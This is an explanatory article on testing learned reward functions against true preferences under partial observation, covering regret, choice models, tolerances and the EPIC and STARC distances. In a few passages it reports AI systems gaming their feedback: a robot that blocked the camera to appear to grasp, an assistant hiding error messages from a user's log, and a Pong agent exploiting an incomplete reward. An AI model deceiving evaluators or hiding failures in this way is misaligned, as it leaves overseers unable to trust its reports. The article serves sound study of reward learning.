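# Testing whether a learned reward function is close enough to true preferences when they are only partly observed

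## What is tested, and what partial observation hides

A reward function assigns a number to each situation that an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, can bring about, with high numbers for what a person wants and low numbers for what they do not want. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple formula that calculates reward from the robot's sensor readings, but a robot that maximises this reward may not do what the designer intended. Engineers therefore often fit the reward function to people's judgements instead of writing it by hand.

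The best-known use of this idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process and calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A learned reward is an estimate of what people want, so it can be wrong, and the errors are hardest to find when the people who gave the feedback, or the system that learned from it, observed only part of the situation.

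### Policy, return and regret

Suppose a robot clears ten plates from a table after dinner, and the household's true reward is 1 point for each plate that reaches the sink whole and −5 points for each plate broken. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The return is the total reward over one sequence of events, here one evening. Many formulations discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, before adding the rewards up. This example uses γ = 1, so every plate counts the same whenever it arrives.

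A slow policy gets eight plates to the sink before the evening ends and never breaks one, so its return is always 8. A fast policy handles all ten plates but drops one on half of all evenings. Its return is 10 when it drops nothing and 9 − 5 = 4 when it drops a plate. Its expected return, the average over all chance outcomes, is therefore 7. This makes it worse than the slow policy, even though it gets a higher return on half of all evenings.

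Regret is the expected return that the household loses by using a given policy instead of the best one available:

regret of a policy = (highest expected return of any available policy) − (expected return of this policy)

If the robot can follow only these two policies, the fast one has a regret of 8 − 7 = 1 and the slow one has a regret of 0.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The engineers do not know the household's 1 and −5. They can show someone recordings of two evenings, A and B, and ask which was better. To get from the answers to a reward they need a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's true reward to the choices they make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

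probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

Here G is the return, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. If a fast evening without breakages has a return of 10 and a slow evening has a return of 8, the difference is 2. Since 1 / (1 + e^−2) is about 0.88, the model predicts that the person picks the fast evening 88% of the time. Equal returns give 50%. Between a slow evening and one with a broken plate, the difference is 4, and the predicted chance of picking the slow evening is 98%. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also multiply the difference by a factor that expresses how reliably choices follow returns. A factor of 0.5 lowers the 88% to 73%.

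Learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer returns from choices. If people choose A over B 88% of the time, A's fitted return should be higher than B's by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. Real data rarely contain many votes on one pair, so training adjusts the reward function to make the full set of recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues did this with pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and compared the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

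Only differences between returns enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every return changes neither the predictions nor the ranking of policies. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier proof that the choices determine the returns up to such a constant, and therefore the best policy, if the evaluator sees everything, the choice model is correct and comparisons are unlimited. This is no longer guaranteed when the evaluator sees only part of what happens.

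Demonstrations are the other main source of learned rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the method to work by Russell in 1998 and by Ng and Russell in 2000. It also needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences. If an algorithm assumes that a clumsy demonstrator acts perfectly, it will infer that the demonstrator prefers the clumsy behaviour. Some tasks also have no demonstrator. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, whose movements a person can judge but not perform.

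### Three kinds of partial observation

Researchers use "partial observability" for several different gaps, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

An evaluator may see only part of what the agent did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators answered honestly about the video they saw. OpenAI's researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth.

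Lang and colleagues study the same problem in software. An assistant installs a program, and the user sees only a log, from which the assistant can divert error messages. Because the user sees only the log, they compare what they think happened. The formula for the choice probability therefore uses the return the user expects given what they saw, instead of the true return. That expectation depends on a belief model, which is an assumption about what people infer from an empty log. In the kitchen, if a camera showed only the table, anyone who assumed that all went well could not tell a dropped plate from a delivered one.

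People can also miss a difference that is in full view. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference by an attention factor that varies from one comparison to the next. With a factor of 0.1, a true difference of 2 produces a 55% majority where the standard model would predict 88%, and fitting the standard model gives a difference of only 0.2. So a nearly even vote may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people spotted. Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's constructed example, A is better than B, but people are ten times as sensitive to the gap between B and a third option, C, as to the gap between A and C. The fitted reward ranks B above A, even though the majority favours the better option in every pair.

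**What the data cover.** Evaluators may see everything in the clips they get, but the clips can leave out situations that matter later. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but they also tried using only comparisons from the beginning. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of strokes. The learned reward had captured part of the true one. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered, and more comparisons of the same early games would have added little information about them.

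*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the data do not determine the reward outside the coverage of the comparisons. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies a restricted case in which the labelling budget covers reward labels for only some of the possible states, and examines which states to label to get the best policy. The choice matters because some missing labels do more harm than others, and a label missing from a state that no sensible policy visits does little.

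Coverage also affects how much can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the leading term of the error grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of comparisons and C is larger when the data cover the best policy's states and actions less well. If C is four times as large, the same guarantee therefore requires about four times as many comparisons.

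**What the learner sees.** Here the person giving feedback has all the relevant information, but the system learning from it does not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. Its example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The chatbot's makers ask customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it. The system receives the questions and answers but not the customers' incomes, so it must assign the grant information the same value for everyone.

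Suppose, for example, that 80% of users have high incomes and prefer the other content by 1 point, while the remaining 20% prefer the grant information by 10. If everyone votes in their own interest, the other content wins 80% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit places it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, above the grant information. Yet the average benefit of the grant information is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points per user, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard fit ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others, which does not reflect how strongly a minority feels.

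The missing feature can also be a state that changes over time. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a user's beliefs, goals and mood, when the system receives only text and clicks. Two conversations can reach the same message with the user in different states, and the same reply then deserves different rewards. A reward model that takes in only the latest message assigns it the same reward in both. Zolnouri and Cayci's learner uses a model of how the hidden states change to update their probabilities, and they show how errors in that model affect the estimated reward.

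### The question, and two ways of getting it wrong

The test checks whether the policy that is best under the learned reward does well enough under the true one. The two rewards can differ and still pass. For example, a learned reward that doubles all the household's numbers leads to the same policy and has no regret.

Now suppose the evaluators had the camera that shows only the table, and the engineers learned a reward of 1 point for every plate that leaves the table. Under this reward the fast policy earns 10 every evening and the slow one 8, so the robot follows the fast policy, and the household's regret is 1. The learned reward is acceptable if this regret is no larger than the tolerance, the largest regret the tester will accept, which must be fixed beforehand. The reward is therefore acceptable with a tolerance of 2 but suboptimal with a tolerance of 0.5.

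The verdict also depends on what the robot can do. If it can also sweep all ten plates onto the floor, the learned reward for doing so is again 10, the same as for the fast policy, but the true return is −50 and the regret is 58. Because the learned reward doesn't favour either policy, a careful test has to consider every policy that ties for best. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) does this in its condition for exact alignment, which requires every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to be optimal under the human's.

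Brown and colleagues count a reward function as approximately aligned if the loss is at most ε from every starting situation, not just on average. They verify this using a test with a limited number of questions, which can make two kinds of error. It can accept a suboptimal reward, so that a household gets a robot that regularly breaks plates but scores perfectly on its learned reward. It can also reject an acceptable reward, which wastes the feedback already collected and may leave people with something worse in the meantime. Brown and colleagues limit the probability of each error separately, because a test that rejects every reward would never make the first error but would be useless.

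A tester cannot look up the true reward and compute the regret. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that reward functions are not directly observable in any type of data. Data contain choices and actions, and inferring a reward from them requires an assumption about people. Asking the person outright does not get around this. Brown and colleagues distinguish explicit values, which somebody can write down as a function, from implicit ones, which show only when the person answers questions or acts, and they regard the implicit case as the most general. More feedback of the same kind cannot stand in for the true reward either. Evaluators who watched the grasping robot through the same camera would have kept approving of it, so a learned reward could have predicted their approval perfectly and still differed from the true reward.

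Researchers can test a learned reward most directly in simulations, where a built-in reward can stand in for the true one. Using 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, as measured by the built-in reward. But they had first removed that reward's penalty for large torques in the robot's joints, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. This made the comparison fair to the evaluators, but the result therefore provides no evidence about drawbacks they could not see.

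## Setting the standard for an acceptable reward

The kitchen robot's learned reward passed with a tolerance of 2 and failed with a tolerance of 0.5, for the same robot and household. A tester who picks the tolerance after seeing the results can therefore get either verdict. The verdict can also depend on what the reward is for, which environment the agent will use it in, how the loss is measured, and how often the test is allowed to be wrong. The tester should make all of these choices, including the tolerance, before examining any data.

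### Three standards

Suppose an agent can follow four policies, A, B, C and D, with true expected returns of 10, 9.5, 4 and 0. A learned reward also assigns each policy an expected return, and training on it should produce the policy with the highest one. The tester could require the learned reward to rank all the policies in the same order as the true reward, to have the same best policies, or only to have a best policy whose regret is within the tolerance.

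The table below applies these standards to four learned rewards, using normalised regret, which expresses the loss as a share of everything that was at stake:

normalised regret = (highest true return − true return of the chosen policy) / (highest true return − lowest true return)

Choosing B loses 0.5 out of a possible 10, a normalised regret of 0.05. Choosing C loses 6, a normalised regret of 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.1, choosing B is acceptable and choosing C is not.

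| Learned reward | Returns it gives A, B, C, D | Same ranking? | Same best policy? | Normalised regret | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values doubled | 20, 19, 8, 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| A first, the rest reversed | 10, 0, 4, 9.5 | No | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B first | 9, 10, 4, 0 | No | No | 0.05 | Yes |
| C first | 9, 8, 10, 0 | No | No | 0.6 | No |

**The same ranking** is the most demanding standard, and it is stricter than the table suggests because an agent can usually randomise. A learned reward that gives the four policies 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0 has them in the right order. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose between A and D, its expected true return is 5, which is better than C's 4. The learned reward also gives the coin toss 5 but gives C 9.8, so its ranking is wrong once randomised policies are included.

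Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions. The changes are:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This moves reward earlier or later. For example, the kitchen robot could gain half a point when it picks up a plate and lose it again when the plate leaves its hand.
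- S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of the same action but keeps their average. If a plate carried fast has a 5% chance of breaking, the household's reward for carrying it averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.7. A learned reward of 0.7 for every plate carried fast, broken or not, therefore gives the same ranking.

At most, these changes rescale all the policies' expected returns by the same factor and add the same constant to each. Every policy therefore has the same normalised regret under the learned and true rewards, which helps when training does not quite reach the best policy. An agent that falls short by 5% of the range of expected returns under the learned reward also falls short by 5% under the true one.

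**The same best policies.** Here only the top of the ranking has to be right. Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for this too. Choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state. The new reward R₂ has the same best policies as the old one if, for some such choice and for every action a in every state s,

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were best under the old reward. The average is over the states s′ that the action can lead to. The best actions achieve the full value of the state and all others fall short, but there is no limit on how far short, so the remaining policies can come in almost any order.

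This makes the standard too weak if training is imperfect. With the second reward in the table, an agent that finds A does no harm, but one that settles for the second-best policy follows D, which is the worst under the true preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent because practical algorithms often miss the optimum.

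The standard is also too strict in two ways. It rejects the reward that puts B first, although the loss is only 0.5. And if A and B were equally good, it would reject a learned reward that favoured A, although choosing A would lose nothing. Brown and colleagues' condition for exact alignment avoids the second problem, because it only requires the learned reward's best policies to be among the truly best ones. Requiring only that the truly best policies be among the learned reward's best would be too weak. A reward of zero everywhere would pass, because it makes every policy optimal, but an agent trained on it could do anything.

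The standard of **regret within a tolerance** accepts the reward that puts B first and rejects the one that puts C first, as most people would want. Like the previous standard, it has the weakness that it covers only the policies that are best under the learned reward. A tester who expects training to stop early should either require more of the ranking to be right or measure the regret of the policies that training produces.

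### What the reward is for

Skalse and colleagues offer a way to choose between the standards. They treat each use of a reward as a function g that maps a reward to an output, such as the set of optimal policies. Ambiguity between two rewards R₁ and R₂ is acceptable for that use if g(R₁) = g(R₂), because the output is the same whichever one the learner ends up with.

They describe feedback in the same way. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited feedback would reveal if R were the true reward. A learner that fits the feedback perfectly can still end up with any reward that has the same f. The feedback is therefore good enough for the purpose if

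f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

If the condition fails, more feedback of the same kind cannot guarantee the right output. A tester can find out whether the condition holds before collecting any feedback.

If the learned reward will be used to train an agent all the way to an optimal policy, it only needs to have the right best policies. A buyer choosing among finished robots from several suppliers needs a reward that ranks them correctly, because the best possible policy may not be on offer. If A were unavailable, the second reward in the table would lead the buyer to D. For deciding whether a robot's work is worth its price, even the doubled reward gives the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate point out a similar difference in learning from demonstrations. Inferred preferences need not match a person's real intentions if the aim is to imitate the person and they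 help with that, but they should match as closely as possible if the aim is to understand what the person wants.

The condition is all or nothing, so a reward that leads to B instead of A counts as a failure however small the loss. Skalse and Abate also have a version that allows the learned reward to be a small distance from the true one, which requires a suitable way to measure that distance. A tolerance on regret is more direct, because it limits the loss itself.

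### When the environment changes

Whether a learned reward is acceptable depends on the environment where it is used. Suppose the household's robot learned a reward that gives 0.7 for every plate carried fast, and the household then installs a rubber floor on which plates never break. The true return of the fast policy rises to 10, while that of the slow policy stays at 8. The learned reward still gives the fast policy only 7, so the robot keeps carrying plates slowly and has a regret of 2, even though the same reward ranked every policy correctly in the old kitchen.

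Skalse and Abate give an example in which two rewards are equivalent in one environment but call for opposite behaviour in another. An agent moves around a slippery grid, where each step takes it to the intended square or to one of the two squares diagonally beside it, with all three equally likely. One reward could give 3 points for landing directly to the right and nothing for the diagonals. Another could take away 1 point for landing directly to the right and give 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point for an attempt to go right. If steps to the left have the same numbers with the signs reversed, the two rewards are equivalent on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the agent should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

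A small change in the discount factor γ can do similar damage. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for 5 points or take a detour through a halfway point for 0 points. The learned reward is correct for the direct route, but it gives 900 points for reaching the halfway point and −1,000 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 points, which is correct. With γ = 0.89, it is worth 900 − 890 = 10 points, so the agent prefers it to the direct route.

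Skalse and Abate prove that these problems are general. For the three standard models of how demonstrators behave, any difference in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right best policies in the new environment. So does any difference in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. This doesn't mean that a learned reward will usually fail after transfer. For example, a learning algorithm that favours simple rewards might never produce the 900 and the −1,000. Skalse and Abate also show that the first problem can disappear if rewards depend only on the state and the action. This requires the true reward to have that form too, but the household's reward for carrying a plate also depends on whether the plate breaks.

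The first problem affects comparisons of recordings less, because someone who sees one plate arrive and another break can judge the two outcomes separately. If the camera doesn't show the floor, the comparisons lose that advantage. In either case, the tester should name the environment in which the agent will work and measure regret there. If the agent will work in several environments, the reward should meet the standard in each.

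### How to measure the loss

The limit that Brown and colleagues set on the loss from every starting situation has a formal version, ε-value alignment. In a given environment, a policy π′ is ε-value aligned with a true reward R if, for every state s,

V\*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε.

V\*(s) is the highest expected true return any policy can get starting from s, and V′(s) is the expected true return of π′ from the same state. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. For a learned reward, this has to hold for every policy that is optimal under that reward.

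A robot can meet a limit on average regret without being ε-value aligned. Suppose it loses nothing on 99 evenings out of 100, but on the other there is a power cut and it loses 40 points by breaking plates in the dark. Its average regret is 0.4, which is within a tolerance of 1, but it isn't ε-value aligned with ε = 1 because it loses 40 in the dark kitchen. The definition also covers states that the robot's policy would never reach on its own. That is excessive if those states cannot occur, but sensible if someone else might put the robot in one of them. A limit on the average is suitable for small losses that even out over time, while a limit for every state is better where a single bad evening would be unacceptable.

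The ε in this definition is an absolute amount, in the units of the true reward. It's easy to interpret if those units are concrete, such as money or broken plates. Otherwise, a regret of 0.5 may be large or small, and multiplying the reward by 100 turns it into 50. Normalised regret solves this by dividing regret by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies, which Skalse and Abate also use to scale regret.

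Normalised regret depends on how bad the worst policy is. If D's true return were −90 instead of 0, choosing C would still lose 6 points, but its normalised regret would drop from 0.6 to 0.06, and a tolerance of 0.1 would accept it. A tester who reports normalised regret should therefore say what the worst policy was, and should also set an absolute limit wherever the units allow it. If all policies are equally good, the range is zero and normalised regret is undefined, but no choice of policy can cause regret.

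### Choosing the tolerance and the confidence level

The tolerance for loss has to be based on the consequences of a wrong verdict, because the theory does not supply it. Brown and colleagues take ε and the permitted rates of the two errors as given, and look for the shortest test that satisfies them. The results on ambiguity establish which rewards are interchangeable, but not how much loss a person should accept.

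In the kitchen, the best policy earns 8 points an evening. If the household could earn 7 by clearing the table themselves, a robot with a regret above 1 is worse than no robot, so the tolerance should be at most 1. If collecting enough feedback to improve the reward would be as bad for the household as losing 0.3 points an evening, a regret below 0.3 isn't worth removing, so there is little reason to set the tolerance any lower. The household can decide where to set it between 0.3 and 1.

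The confidence level depends on the costs of the two mistakes relative to each other. Let p be the probability, given the test result, that the reward is suboptimal. If accepting a suboptimal reward costs K and rejecting an acceptable one costs L, acceptance has the lower expected cost when

p × K < (1 − p) × L, or p < L / (K + L).

If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the tester should accept only if p is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, p has to be below 1%. This rule treats all suboptimal rewards as equally bad. If some would be disastrous, the tester can add a second limit, for example allowing at most a 10% chance of regret above 1 and at most a 0.1% chance of regret above 40.

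This probability differs from the test's error rates. Suppose 80 out of 100 candidate rewards are suboptimal, and a test wrongly passes 5% of those and wrongly fails 10% of the acceptable ones. The test passes 4 suboptimal rewards and 18 acceptable ones, so about 18% of the 22 rewards that pass are suboptimal, which is above a limit of 10%. To meet that limit with the same rate of wrongly failed rewards, the test could wrongly pass at most 2.5% of the suboptimal ones.

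The calculation requires a prior estimate of how common suboptimal rewards are. Similarly, Skalse and Abate's main definitions must hold for every possible true reward, but if the true reward comes from a known distribution, a tester can instead ask for a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If nobody can justify such a distribution, the guarantee for every possible reward is safer, but fewer learned rewards will meet it.

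## Measuring distance when the true reward is known

Before using a learning method with people, a tester can try it in a simulation. The tester picks a reference reward to stand in for the true one, and a program takes the place of the human evaluator. The program calculates each recording's return under the reference reward and chooses between recordings according to a choice model, such as Bradley–Terry. The learning method receives the recordings and choices, but not the reference reward, and fits its own reward to them. The tester then compares the two rewards. If a method does badly when the evaluator follows the assumed choice model exactly, there is little reason to expect it to do better with people, who don't follow the model exactly.

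The obvious way to compare the two rewards is to train an agent on the learned one and measure its regret under the reference. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and point out that it can reject a correct reward or accept a wrong one. If training fails, the agent does badly even if the learned reward is correct. Conversely, the reward in the previous section that put A first and reversed the rest is wrong, but it would show no regret as long as A was available. Training also takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for every learned reward. For these reasons, several researchers have looked for ways to compare reward functions directly.

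### Why raw numerical distance misleads

A reward function for a few actions is a list of numbers, and the usual distance between two such lists is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This distance is a poor measure of how similarly two reward functions would make an agent behave. With two actions, the rewards (1, 0) and (100, 0) are 99 apart, yet both favour the first action. The rewards (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only about 0.014 apart, but they favour different actions.

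*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for almost any reward, the distance to another reward can fail to reflect how differently the two rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number moves it arbitrarily far away without changing its ranking of policies. Multiplying it by a tiny positive number and by that number's negative gives two rewards that are arbitrarily close but rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance therefore has to ignore positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, the changes that leave the ranking of policies intact.

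### EPIC

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes potential shaping first. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average is over states S and S′ and actions A, which the tester draws at random from fixed distributions. Suppose shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for arriving in s′. It also subtracts Φ(s′) from every reward for leaving s′. The first term in the brackets multiplies the reward for leaving s′ by γ, so it contributes −γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′). The second term cancels the shaping that depends on s, and the third removes what remains. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same adjusted reward.

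The second and third steps, normalising and measuring, come together in one formula. The tester takes a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across it. Correlation ignores scale. The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC does not use information about how actions lead to outcomes in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards for a small grid, one of which has a heavy penalty for falling off a cliff. If the agent never slips, both rewards have the same best policy, and the rollout method would find no difference. If the agent can slip, the best policy under the cliff reward takes a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases.

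### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution. In the old kitchen, the household's true reward and the learned reward of 0.7 for every plate carried fast therefore have a STARC distance of 0, though their EPIC distance is generally not 0. On the rubber floor, their STARC distance is no longer 0.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a compact version of the distance to study how far a wrong choice model can distort a learned reward. For each of the two rewards being compared, it takes the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, then divides that reward by its norm. The distance is half the L2 distance between the two results.

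For a single choice between a few actions, the first step is centring the rewards by subtracting their average. Suppose the true rewards of three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the learned reward swaps the first two.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0 |
| Centre | 0.37, 0.27, −0.63 | 0.27, 0.37, −0.63 |
| Scale to length one | 0.47, 0.34, −0.81 | 0.34, 0.47, −0.81 |

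The scaled rewards differ by 0.13, −0.13 and 0. This difference has length 0.18, and the distance is half of that, 0.09. An agent that follows the learned reward takes the second action and has a regret of 0.1. For the misleading pairs from earlier, the same steps give a distance of 0 between (1, 0) and (100, 0), and a distance of 1, the maximum, between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01).

In larger environments, finding the shortest equivalent reward can be difficult. Skalse and colleagues offer an alternative first step that needs only a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and the expected return V(s) of that policy from each state:

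C(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is the state that the action actually leads to. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the two V terms remove shaping. A tester can estimate the average and both V terms by running the simulation, without knowing the transition probabilities. For a single choice and a random policy, V is the average reward, so the calculation is again centring.

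### Bounding regret from above and below

A distance is useful for testing when a small value guarantees a small loss. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that switches from any policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The switch may lower the true return, and the switching loss is the largest such drop. It is at least as large as the regret of a policy that is best under the learned reward, because it covers the switch from the truly best policy to that one.

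An upper bound means that, for some constant U,

switching loss ≤ U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × distance.

A lower bound means that, for some positive constant L, the switching loss is at least L times the same product. Without it, a small distance would still ensure a small loss under the upper bound, but harmless rewards could also have large distances. Skalse and colleagues prove both bounds for every STARC distance, assuming finitely many states and actions. They also prove that any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room to improve on it for this purpose.

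The example with three actions illustrates what the bounds cover. Under the learned reward (0.9, 1, 0), the first action is worth 0.9, the same as a gamble with a 90% chance of the second action and a 10% chance of the third. Their true values are 1 and 0.81, so the switching loss is 0.19. A different learned reward, (1, 0.7, 0), ranks the best action first, so its regret is zero. Its STARC distance from the true reward is nevertheless 0.10, slightly more than that of the first learned reward, because under it the second action is worth no more than a gamble with a 70% chance of the first action and a 30% chance of the third. The true values of these two options are 0.9 and 0.7, so the switching loss is 0.2. In both cases the switching loss is about twice the distance, while the regret is 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

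The STARC distance between two rewards is therefore 0 exactly when they rank policies the same way, which is the demanding standard from the previous section. For a tester who only needs regret within a tolerance, a small enough distance is sufficient but not necessary, so a cut-off on distance will reject some acceptable rewards. The cut-off also has to suit the environment, because U and L depend on the environment.

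EPIC has a weaker guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is best under the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reference reward (its root mean square) and K is larger when the coverage distribution under-represents moves that the two best policies make. The bound holds in environments the tester has never tried, as long as the coverage is adequate. In practice it can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, there are 4,096 conceivable moves, and if the coverage is uniform, K can be as large as 4,096. If all rewards are 1 or −1, an EPIC distance of 0.001 then guarantees only that the regret is below about 1,300. No policy could lose more than 40 in the first place.

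Skalse and colleagues' more basic objection is that the bound scales with the size of the reward instead of the range of returns the agent can influence. Suppose the kitchen light flickers at random, and both the true and the learned reward add 1,000 points when it is on and subtract 1,000 when it is off. They disagree completely on plates, which are worth about a point each. The two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, with an EPIC distance of around 0.001, but the learned reward leads to the worst possible handling of plates. STARC averages out the light, because the robot cannot affect it, and gives a distance of 1.

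Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has no lower bound, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, a distance that, unlike EPIC, takes account of how actions lead to outcomes. They did not prove an upper bound for it, and Skalse and colleagues construct an environment in which it has no lower bound.

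### What the experiments found

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models by four methods, all using artificial data from a program with access to the reference reward, and added a reward they designed, called Mirage. Mirage equals the reference everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table lists each reward's EPIC distance from the reference for three sources of sampled moves. It also lists the true return of agents trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

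| Reward | Random agent | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference itself | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
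| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a high return, even in the maze with the moved wall. The last column also shows how noisy the rollout method is. Agents trained on the comparison-based reward did better than agents trained on the reference, which could not happen if training always found the best policy.

The exception is Mirage, which appears closer to the reference than any of the learned rewards when the moves come from a random agent or an expert, even though agents trained on it do about as badly as any in the table. Only the mixture of random and expert moves visits the out-of-the-way spot often enough to reveal the problem, because the expert's moves get the agent around the wall and the random ones then take it off course. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible moves, and add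 that every black-box test, including the rollout method, has this limitation.

Skalse and colleagues compared many distances, including EPIC, DARD and several versions of STARC, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Details of the calculation can matter more than the choice of distance. When they kept EPIC's first step but replaced the L2 norm with one based on the largest single value, the correlation dropped from 0.78 to 0.05.

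Reward distances are harder to measure in large environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that an exact EPIC calculation needs the reward for every possible move, so testers must usually estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with STARC on a simulated robot arm, using a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a reward that differed from the reference only by shaping, though the true distance was 0. For the exact opposite of the reference, they estimated 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so estimates like these can help a tester choose between learning methods, but they can't show that a reward meets a fixed standard when an equivalent reward scores 0.90.

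### Comparing rankings of trajectories

EPIC and STARC compare rewards move by move. The trajectory alignment coefficient instead compares how two rewards rank trajectories, which are whole courses of events such as one evening in the kitchen. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it using Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

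coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

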